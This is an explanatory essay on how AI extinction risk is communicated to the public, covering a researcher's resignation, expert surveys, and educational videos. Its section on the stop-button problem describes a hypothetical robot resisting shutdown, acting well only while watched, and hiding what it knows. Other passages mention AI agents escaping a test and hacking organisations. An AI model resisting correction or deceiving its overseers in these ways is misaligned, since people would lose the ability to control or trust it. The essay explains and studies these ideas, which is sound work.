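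Older research on persuasion helps explain why people listen to employees who resign. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the justice system from a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Speakers gain credibility by arguing against their own interests, as an employee who gives up shares to criticise a company seems to do.

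Messengers probably also have more influence on people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of the Harvard audience members who knew little about the topic raised their estimate of the risk after the talk and discussion, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The newcomers may have trusted the speakers, or they may have found the argument convincing on first hearing. The results can't separate these explanations because everyone heard the same speakers.

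### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code.

In the thread, which Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* describes, he wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought that many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt compelled to stay in the race in case somebody less careful won it. He hoped that American companies would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

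This claim was narrower than it sounded. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but not fake. According to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), he told NBC a day later that current models posed no significant risk and that he was worried about models a year or more away. He also said he had no reason to doubt Amodei's principles. He blamed competition for making companies cut corners whatever their leaders believed.

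Several of Coxon's former colleagues supported him in public. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his estimate of more than 10%. Infobae's *Elon Musk califica las advertencias sobre la IA como “operación psicológica”* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, said that more senior staff at Anthropic worried more. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

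Politicians then cited the insiders as evidence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Senator Sanders as saying that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Hubinger's number probably alarmed the public more than it would have his colleagues. Axios explains that in an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something new. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

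### Why this warning spread

Within days Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Leike was far better known in the field than Coxon. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, is a Nobel laureate. Expertise therefore can't explain the difference.

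Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had interviewed Coxon, gave three reasons in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Coxon was leaving the industry and no longer had "skin in the game", his claims were severe, and AI systems had just hacked several organisations. Lichtenberg adds a fourth reason, public anger about data centres. Opposition to data centres became the majority view in February and March 2026, so Coxon was speaking to people who already disliked the industry.

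None of these explains the difference alone. Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning, but attracted about a hundredth of the attention. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter followed the hacking, came amid anger about data centres, and had much more senior signatories, but it drew a smaller political response than Coxon's post. The post was different in that it came from one person who had given something up, made a blunt claim about death, and immediately won the support of people still at the company. With only a few cases to compare, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

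Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people copy each other's judgements. Suppose each person has a private opinion about a warning that is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong:

1. The first two people both find the warning convincing and endorse it in public.
2. The third person has doubts, but reasons that two endorsements outweigh her single doubt, so she endorses it too.
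3. Everyone after her sees even more endorsements and does the same, whatever they privately think.

In a cascade, a thousand endorsements contain no more evidence than the first two. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views of Coxon's warning are not evidence for or against it. Hubinger's support is stronger evidence than a stranger's repost because he had his own knowledge of Anthropic's work.

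### How critics attacked Coxon's standing

Musk wrote that the resignation looked staged and later called the wave of warnings a psychological operation. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, said the posts seemed choreographed. Neither offered any evidence, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026), and Musk had a business interest because xAI competes with Anthropic. He still took the danger itself seriously, having put the risk from AI as high as 20%, and he later joined Amodei and Sam Altman in calling for slower development.

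Others attacked Coxon's experience and connections. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) said that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic, though Axios reported four. It also said that he had received a $20,000 scholarship from one of Moskovitz's foundations in 2022, and that three campaigners on AI risk had shared his thread within 15 minutes. Coxon had also spent years at OpenAI, so his short time at Anthropic weakens what he said about that company more than what he said about the industry.

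The claim that Jacob Coxon had nothing to gain was slightly too strong. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he would have started to receive them two months later, but that he still had shares in OpenAI. The OpenAI shares would probably lose value if governments did what he asked, so owning them gives him little reason to exaggerate.

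David Sacks made a better objection, that a forecast isn't a disclosure. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter sympathetic to Sacks, sets out his argument. Coxon brought no document and revealed no hidden incident, and when *WIRED* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Sacks is right about the distinction, and Coxon partly agrees. He rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. His colleagues' replies support his account of what they believe, but don't show that their beliefs are correct.

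The most damaging charge against Coxon was about his honesty. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises an investigation by Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication. Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm that had worked for Yudkowsky helped arrange Coxon's interviews, and said it had seen an email in which the firm tried to book one. But when Fox News had asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on coming forward, he had replied, "Not at all". He may have thought the question was about his decision to resign, which he says he made alone. He had also told CNN that he wrote the thread with a friend and asked people to share it. If the report is accurate, though, his answer on Fox was at best incomplete, and viewers who learned of the firm's role had some reason to trust him less.

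A warning can be sincere even if the person giving it had help with publicity. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) is one of the more careful attacks on Coxon. Goertzel, an AI researcher, calls the episode a well-organised media strategy by a movement Coxon already belonged to, but accepts that Coxon is technically skilled and that his fear seems heartfelt. Almost all these criticisms concern whether Coxon can be trusted, and only Sacks's addresses whether he had evidence of danger.

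### Company leaders and scientists

Coxon had an advantage over the executives he used to work for. Pollsters have found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while the Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The two questions differ, and people may trust scientists in general more than AI researchers, many of whom work for the companies. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that people start out trusting a scientist outside the industry far more than the chief executive of an AI company.

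An employee who resigns can have much of the inside knowledge an executive has, without the same obvious motive. This would help explain why so many people paid attention to Coxon, though a view count doesn't show whether viewers trusted him.

Distrust of executives doesn't necessarily make people less worried about AI. A listener who discounts both Amodei's warnings and the reassurances of Nvidia's Jensen Huang has to rely on other messengers or her own judgement. Distrust may also increase her concern, if she decides that people she doesn't trust shouldn't be building something so powerful.

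### When experts disagree

Listeners who turn from executives to scientists find that the scientists disagree with one another. An NBC panel included two safety researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. Infobae reports that Kapoor agreed that the companies had been reckless but not that this pointed to catastrophe. Viewers could easily have missed how much he and the researchers agreed on.

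Research on other subjects suggests that visible disagreement makes people less willing to support action. In a 2014 experiment with 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy. Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that the way reporters present disagreement also matters. He told people exactly how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions. Even with these numbers, people who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which the panel largely agreed from those on which it was split.

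However, Kasperson and colleagues argued that disputes between experts can make people doubt that anybody understands a hazard, so disagreement could increase fear. The two findings are compatible, because a person may become both more uneasy and less sure that any particular law would help.

Campaigners on climate change can tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. AI researchers disagree about the risks of AI, so campaigners on AI risk can honestly do no more than report how expert opinion is divided, and the available surveys seem to give very different answers.

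### Two ways of asking AI researchers

In late 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

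A team at University College London thought that a few powerful people were drowning out most researchers, according to Tech Brew (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe their survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest ever. They asked, "What worries you most about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Karanam sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for other misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that the survey "suggests not".

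The surveys measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Imagine 100 researchers who all think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90% chance that criminals will misuse it. They would all say 10% if asked for the probability of extinction. But if asked what worries them most, they might all write "misuse", and existential risk would score zero. The UCL question measures salience, much as the Existential Risk Observatory does when it asks the public to name possible causes of extinction. The UCL result is good evidence that most AI researchers don't spend their time worrying about extinction, but it can't show that they think extinction is very unlikely.

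The 3.4% also leaves out answers that mentioned only alignment and control, the problem at the centre of the researchers' warning. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, so the two groups together make up at most 7.4%, since some answers may have mentioned both. That is still a small minority, but control then ranks alongside jobs. Karanam found that the share mentioning existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. This is mild evidence against the marketing charge, since people whose employers profit from talk of extinction might be expected to mention it more often.

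The AI Impacts figures also have problems. The median estimate was 5% for any catastrophe caused by AI, but 10% for one caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the reversal still suggests that many were giving rough impressions rather than careful estimates. People with strong views may also be more willing to answer. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, turned down an invitation to such a survey. She speculates in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the respondents are likely to be more junior people and people keen to be heard. The UCL survey also relied on volunteers, so it may have a similar bias.

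Both surveys are also out of date. The UCL team questioned researchers in summer 2024 (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025), two years before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Some of the researchers who wrote about misuse might answer differently now.

Even an up-to-date survey would not settle how much the public should defer to AI researchers on this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Such an expert can speak with authority about how models learn without ever having considered why a system might resist being switched off.

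## Whether videos and talks can convey the technical argument

Most people, including experts who have never considered why an AI system might resist shutdown, could learn the argument in a few minutes. Many video makers now try to teach it. *The Alignment Problem Explained*, a single episode from the popular educational channel Crash Course, covers misuse, misalignment and instrumental goals. The episode answers "Well, maybe" when it asks whether a robot dedicated to a good cause could end up destroying the world.

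Such videos will reduce dismissal only if people dismiss the warnings because nobody has explained them properly. Researchers in other fields have long doubted that assumption.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that people reject a scientific claim because they lack information, so supplying it will persuade them. Science communication researchers named the model around the end of the 1980s, mainly to criticise it.

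Their best-known counterexample comes from sheep farming. After Chernobyl in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep there. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that the scientists had assumed caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but the hills were peaty. The farmers distrusted the scientists because their advice kept turning out wrong, so more information from the same scientists would not have helped.

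Surveys also give the model little support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts were only slightly more favourable towards science. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that among 1,540 Americans, those who knew most about science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate change, rather than the most worried about it. Their views were closer to those that prevailed among people who shared their values.

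Information can still change minds. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark found in 2016 that very few people could explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and that reading about 400 words on the mechanism made people more likely to accept that the warming was real. This is encouraging for videos about AI, which also explain a mechanism. But understanding how greenhouse gases trap heat leaves little reason to doubt the warming, whereas viewers who understand the off-switch argument perfectly may still share Thorstad's doubts about the later steps. A video about AI therefore succeeds if viewers can state the argument and its assumptions correctly, whether or not they end up worried.

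Explanation should most help people who have rejected a claim that researchers don't make, or who have an obvious question nobody has answered. Johnson (2023), in *Robert Miles Makes Accessible AI Safety Videos*, recalls telling a small group of students about the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. They asked whether it would be like *Terminator*, why it would want resources, whether it would be smart enough to see that paperclips were a dumb goal, and why people couldn't just turn it off. Johnson thought these were great questions, but each needed its own discussion. A video can answer them for millions of people at once. It can do much less to persuade the Americans who told Rethink Priorities that other problems matter more, since their objection was not about how AI works.

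### The stop button, step by step

Miles (2017), in *AI "stop button" problem*, a video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, took up the question of why people couldn't just turn an AI off. Robert Miles is a science communicator who has made videos about AI safety for about a decade. Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, an automated summary of the video, gives his steps:

1. Someone asks a robot for a cup of tea. The robot cares about nothing but the tea, and a baby is in its way. When the owner reaches for the stop button to save the baby, the robot fights her off, because it can't fetch tea once it is off.
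2. The owner makes a press of the button worth as much to the robot as the tea. Pressing it is quicker than making tea, so the robot switches itself off at once. If she makes it worth less, the robot goes back to fighting.
3. She moves the button out of the robot's reach. The robot now has a reason to manipulate her, for example by being careful around the baby while she is watching. Miles compares this to Volkswagen, whose software made its cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test.
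4. She keeps the button secret. A robot that understands people would probably guess that they had built one, and might hide the fact that it knew.
5. She adds a rule for each thing that goes wrong. This works only if she can think of every possible failure in advance.

A small calculation shows why no reward for the button works in the second step. Suppose the tea is worth 10 points and the effort of making it subtracts 3, which leaves 7. If a press of the button is worth 6, the robot will resist it. If a press is worth 8, the robot will press the button itself or provoke somebody into pressing it. The robot is indifferent only at 7, and that number changes with the distance to the kettle.

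The owner wants a corrigible robot. A corrigible system treats its present goal as possibly incomplete or wrong, so it doesn't resist when people try to change the goal or shut it down.

A viewer is likely to suggest each fix, so Miles is answering objections throughout. Good evidence supports teaching this way. In 2008 Derek Muller, who later founded the science channel Veritasium, and his colleagues randomly assigned 364 physics students to different lessons on Newton's laws. Students learned considerably more from lessons that raised and refuted common misconceptions than from a concise lecture. Nobody has run the same test on a video about AI risk.

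Miles presents the button as a simplified model of an unsolved problem. Five months later he made a second video about a promising approach, which TheTVDB's *Stop Button Solution?* (2020) identifies as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this approach the robot has to learn what a person wants, as in the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. This solution also has a limit, according to Summify, because a robot that thought it knew the person's interests better than she did might still override the button.

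The tea example leaves out much of what critics dispute. Miles gives the robot a fixed goal and a good understanding of people, while Thorstad and others doubt that real systems pursue goals this way. The video also predates modern chatbots. Someone who had seen only this video would be unlikely to expect a plain instruction to solve the problem, but one nearly did for some models in Schlatter's tests.

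Some viewers found the example too simple to take seriously. In *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, a discussion on Boing Boing's forum, one complained that programmers could work around all of Miles's concerns with "simple exceptions". Another replied that the tea stood for a much more complex and useful goal. An everyday example is easy to remember, but viewers who take it literally may think of a fix for the tea robot and believe they have solved the whole problem.

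### How Miles works

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles says that people overestimate how much they have to simplify. Some of his technical videos had close to a million views by then. He thinks advertising pushes video makers towards whatever attracts the most viewers, and says that a grant and audience donations free him from that pressure. He publishes irregularly because he abandons videos partway through if he doesn't think they will be the best available on their subject.

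He had also built a program that collected questions from the comments under his videos and posted them to an online group of about 100 people who paid to support his channel. The members discussed the questions and drafted answers, and the program published an answer only after enough of them had approved it. Approval counted for more when it came from members whose own answers had scored well, and the scores were ultimately based on Miles's judgement. The system gave viewers better answers than most comment sections offer, and could alert Miles to points that many people had misunderstood. But because the members were supporters of his channel, they may have been slow to concede that a critic was right.

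Viewers can check the reasoning about the tea robot for themselves, but they can't do this with everything Miles says. On Shapira's programme, *Doom Debates*, he said that the people running AI companies think there is a "double digit chance" that success will drive humanity extinct. Hubinger has given such a figure, but he doesn't run Anthropic, and Amodei, who does, declined to give one. Viewers have to decide whether to trust Miles on this, as they do with any other messenger.

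### An analogy and a fable

Instrumental convergence is harder to show with one robot because it is a claim about many different goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses an analogy with drivers, who nearly all have to stop for fuel wherever they are going. The analogy explains in one sentence why very different goals can lead to the same means, but not why an AI would pursue those means at people's expense. Drivers usually pay for their fuel and wait their turn, much as Thorstad wants money but wouldn't rob a bank. To fill this gap, the supplement argues that a superintelligent machine with strange goals would be indifferent to people, which is the step critics dispute.

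Rational Animations, a channel that Miles narrates, often teaches through animated stories. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is based on a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. In the story, a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that resets time until it gets the outcome they ask for. They ask for her to be far from the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear.

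This is a vivid account of a mistaken target, without a robot or malice. It leaves out instrumental convergence, since the device makes no plans and has no reason to protect itself. It could also mislead viewers into thinking that the danger comes from machines too literal-minded to understand what people mean, when current chatbots usually do understand. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay saying he had never meant that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand human values. His point was that a machine could understand them without pursuing them.

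Someone who knows the story only from the cartoon may never see that note. Videos are generally harder to correct than essays, because YouTube doesn't let creators replace a published video with a new version at the same address. They can add a correction to the description or comments, or make another video, but many viewers will miss it.

### A dramatised forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research while the United States and China race each other, and in one of its two endings a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone. AI in Context, a channel run by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, made a film of it in which the presenter, Aric Floyd, tells the story using pieces on a board. The film had 8.9 million views by December 2025, while the channel's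 team had hoped for between 15,000 and 50,000.

The team thinks the story, Floyd's presenting and the cinematic look kept people watching. But a story can show one event following another without giving viewers a reason to believe that the first would lead to the second. Matt Reardon's main objection to the film was that it didn't make an argument. A viewer could follow all of it and still be unable to say why a misaligned AI would seek power.

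Another critic thought the film should have stressed three caveats:

- The forecast depends heavily on its authors' own guesses.
- Some critics say that the authors' model would have predicted an early date almost regardless of the data.
- The forecast relies on a disputed chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

The same critic said that the film implied broad agreement among experts. But in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AI as capable as people. Some of them may have changed their minds since. Even if the forecast came true, viewers would still need the caveats to tell which parts rested on data and which on guesswork. The title adds to the problem by naming 2027, a date the scenario's writers considered plausible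 but which was somewhat earlier than their median forecasts.

To keep its scripts accurate, the team asks colleagues and outside volunteers for comments, and technical advisers sign off before release. It also looks for stories it can attach technical points to. Its second film was about a real event from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Reardon thought that film did better. Coverage of real events can also mislead viewers, as it did with Facebook's chatbots, but viewers can at least look up what happened.

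### Minutes of attention per dollar

Makers know a great deal about how many people they reach. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used such data to compare channels by the attention they get for their money. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divide the total by the channel's cost in dollars. The last three terms are weights:

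- **Qa** is the value of the audience, where a person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1.
- **Qf** is how well the message comes across and how important it is, where an average video by Miles counts as 1.
- **Qm** is how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12 and his message a weight of 1 on both of the other scales, so the adjusted figure is about 380. For comparison, they calculated that a dollar buys about 8 viewer-minutes through YouTube advertisements and would buy 10 if spent on paying people the average world income to watch.

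Miles replied that both of their inputs were wrong. His channel's own data showed 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos, including the one about the stop button. He put his total funding at only about $300,000, a figure he got by asking an AI research tool. Abramovitch had assumed $100,000 a year for ten years, which Chen explained was meant to include income that Miles gave up to make the videos. The result varies enormously with these choices:

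| Minutes counted | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (first estimate) | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| 46.4 million (his channel's data) | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $1 million | 144 | 1,700 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 479 | 5,700 |

Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from interviews about AI on TikTok, also disputed his result. Correcting his viewer-minutes and costs raised his figure from 18 to 389. Abramovitch stood by a higher cost of $26,000 because he counted weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid. With that cost and Trazzi's corrected total of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, the clips received about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting.

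The two men also disagreed about the weights. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of 0.1, which would reduce 160 to 16 for the same minutes and cost. Trazzi first proposed 2, but after another commenter challenged him he halved it to 1, which would leave the figure at 160. They differed over how well a short clip gets the message across, and over the audience, which Trazzi described as older and richer than usual for TikTok.

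The weight of 12 for Miles's audience is based on weak evidence. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Most of them were at Mox, a community space in San Francisco, or at a local social event, and Abramovitch accepts that this biased the answers towards people already close to AI safety. He was also looking for viewers who might go on to work in the field. That is a reasonable aim for a donor, but it makes the weight little evidence of whether a video would persuade a sceptical member of the public.

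The ranking also changes if views are counted instead of minutes. The commenter Michael Dickens argued that the first minute somebody watches matters far more than the hundredth, and calculated views per dollar. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, while Miles had 7 and Rational Animations had 5. For the technical argument, minutes are probably the better measure, because a clip of a few seconds is too short to explain the five steps of the stop-button problem.

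Abramovitch and Chen disclose that Chen works for Manifund, a funding platform that pays for AI safety videos. Mox has since advertised a three-month fellowship for twenty new video makers, claiming that such work buys "two hours of attention per dollar". Abramovitch had warned that his estimates shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

80,000 Hours was more open about its uncertainty. It thought an hour of video might be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The *AI 2027* film cost about $160,000, including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The film about Grok cost about 40 cents per hour watched.

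### Understanding

None of these figures measures whether viewers understood what they watched. The formula includes a weight for how well the message comes across, but Abramovitch chose it by watching the videos himself and discussing them with others, not by testing viewers. Percy, a director of interactive films, objects that YouTube measures exposure and gives makers no data on what people have learned. The average viewer also saw only 29% of the *AI 2027* film, about 10 minutes, so many probably missed its later events and any explanation that came with them.

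Percy proposes pausing videos to ask viewers questions. In his workshop on AI, audiences say at the start and the end how important they think the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to about 40%, while the share who compare it to the internet falls from about 20% to almost none. Percy treats this shift as a measure of learning, but it measures opinion, because people could change their answer without being able to explain anything new about AI.

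Researchers could easily test whether people understand the stop-button video. They could ask viewers why the robot resists, whether it needs to be conscious or hostile to do so, and what would have to be true of a real system for the example to apply. People who had watched an unrelated video could answer the same questions for comparison. The test would also show whether the video had replaced one misconception with another, such as the belief that all AI systems have a single fixed goal.

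Clear explanations may make people overconfident. In 2017 Lisa Scharrer and colleagues found that people who read popular accounts of scientific findings were more confident in judging the claims for themselves, and felt less need to consult an expert, than people who read versions written for specialists. A well-made video about AI might also make viewers surer of their opinion without making them better informed.

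### Belief before and after a talk

There is slightly more evidence about belief. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department before taking questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports how the audience's views changed.

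About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven broad bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher band, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of another.

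Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title are probably already interested in its argument, which helps explain why the estimates started so high. Self-selection alone can't explain why they rose, since the same people answered both times, but a less interested audience might have reacted differently.

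Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 would have raised their estimate, the share who did falls from 33% to 22%. Respondents may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares had an obvious interest in the result, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

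People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for people who had heard a great deal. This fits the deficit model, although the newcomers may simply have trusted the speakers. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really changed their minds. Given Scharrer's experiment, it could equally mean that the argument had come to seem easier than it is.

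Kestin raised counterarguments with Soares, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares suggest that this point may have made the strongest impression on the ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates. Two people are far too few to establish a pattern. A larger study could compare audiences who heard only the talk with audiences who also heard the objections, and test whether each group could explain both sides.

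The Existential Risk Observatory estimates that its media work has persuaded about 1.8 million people. In its surveys, an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing an article or video, and the Observatory combined results like these with estimates of its total audience. Its founder concedes that the audience estimates, which come mostly from circulation figures, may be too high. Survey participants had also agreed to pay attention, whereas many newspaper readers will have skipped the article.

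### Emails, careers and other action

The clearest evidence that videos lead viewers to act comes from two linked to ControlAI, a campaign group with an online tool for writing to legislators. In May 2025 a small channel, Siliconversations, released a video about how quickly viewers could use the tool. Trazzi reports that it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI that had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

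Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because the whole point of its video was to get viewers to send an email, whereas video makers usually explain AI risk in general and leave a link below the video. That is plausible, but the two channels also have different audiences, and a small channel's regular viewers may be more willing to do what its presenter asks. The figures come from Trazzi's conversations with the people involved, and one person may have sent several emails.

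A high count of emails doesn't show whether the senders could explain the argument, because somebody who believed that robots will hate us could use the tool just as easily. A legislator's staff might discover such a misunderstanding by asking one follow-up question.

Changes of career are slower and harder to trace. Three of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. They presumably had to understand the argument quite well, so they are better evidence than view counts that the videos can teach it. But Abramovitch asked in places where people in AI safety gather, so these answers can't show how often a video has this effect. 80,000 Hours ends its *AI 2027* film with suggested actions and links, though in December 2025 its team was still unsure which action it most wanted viewers to take.
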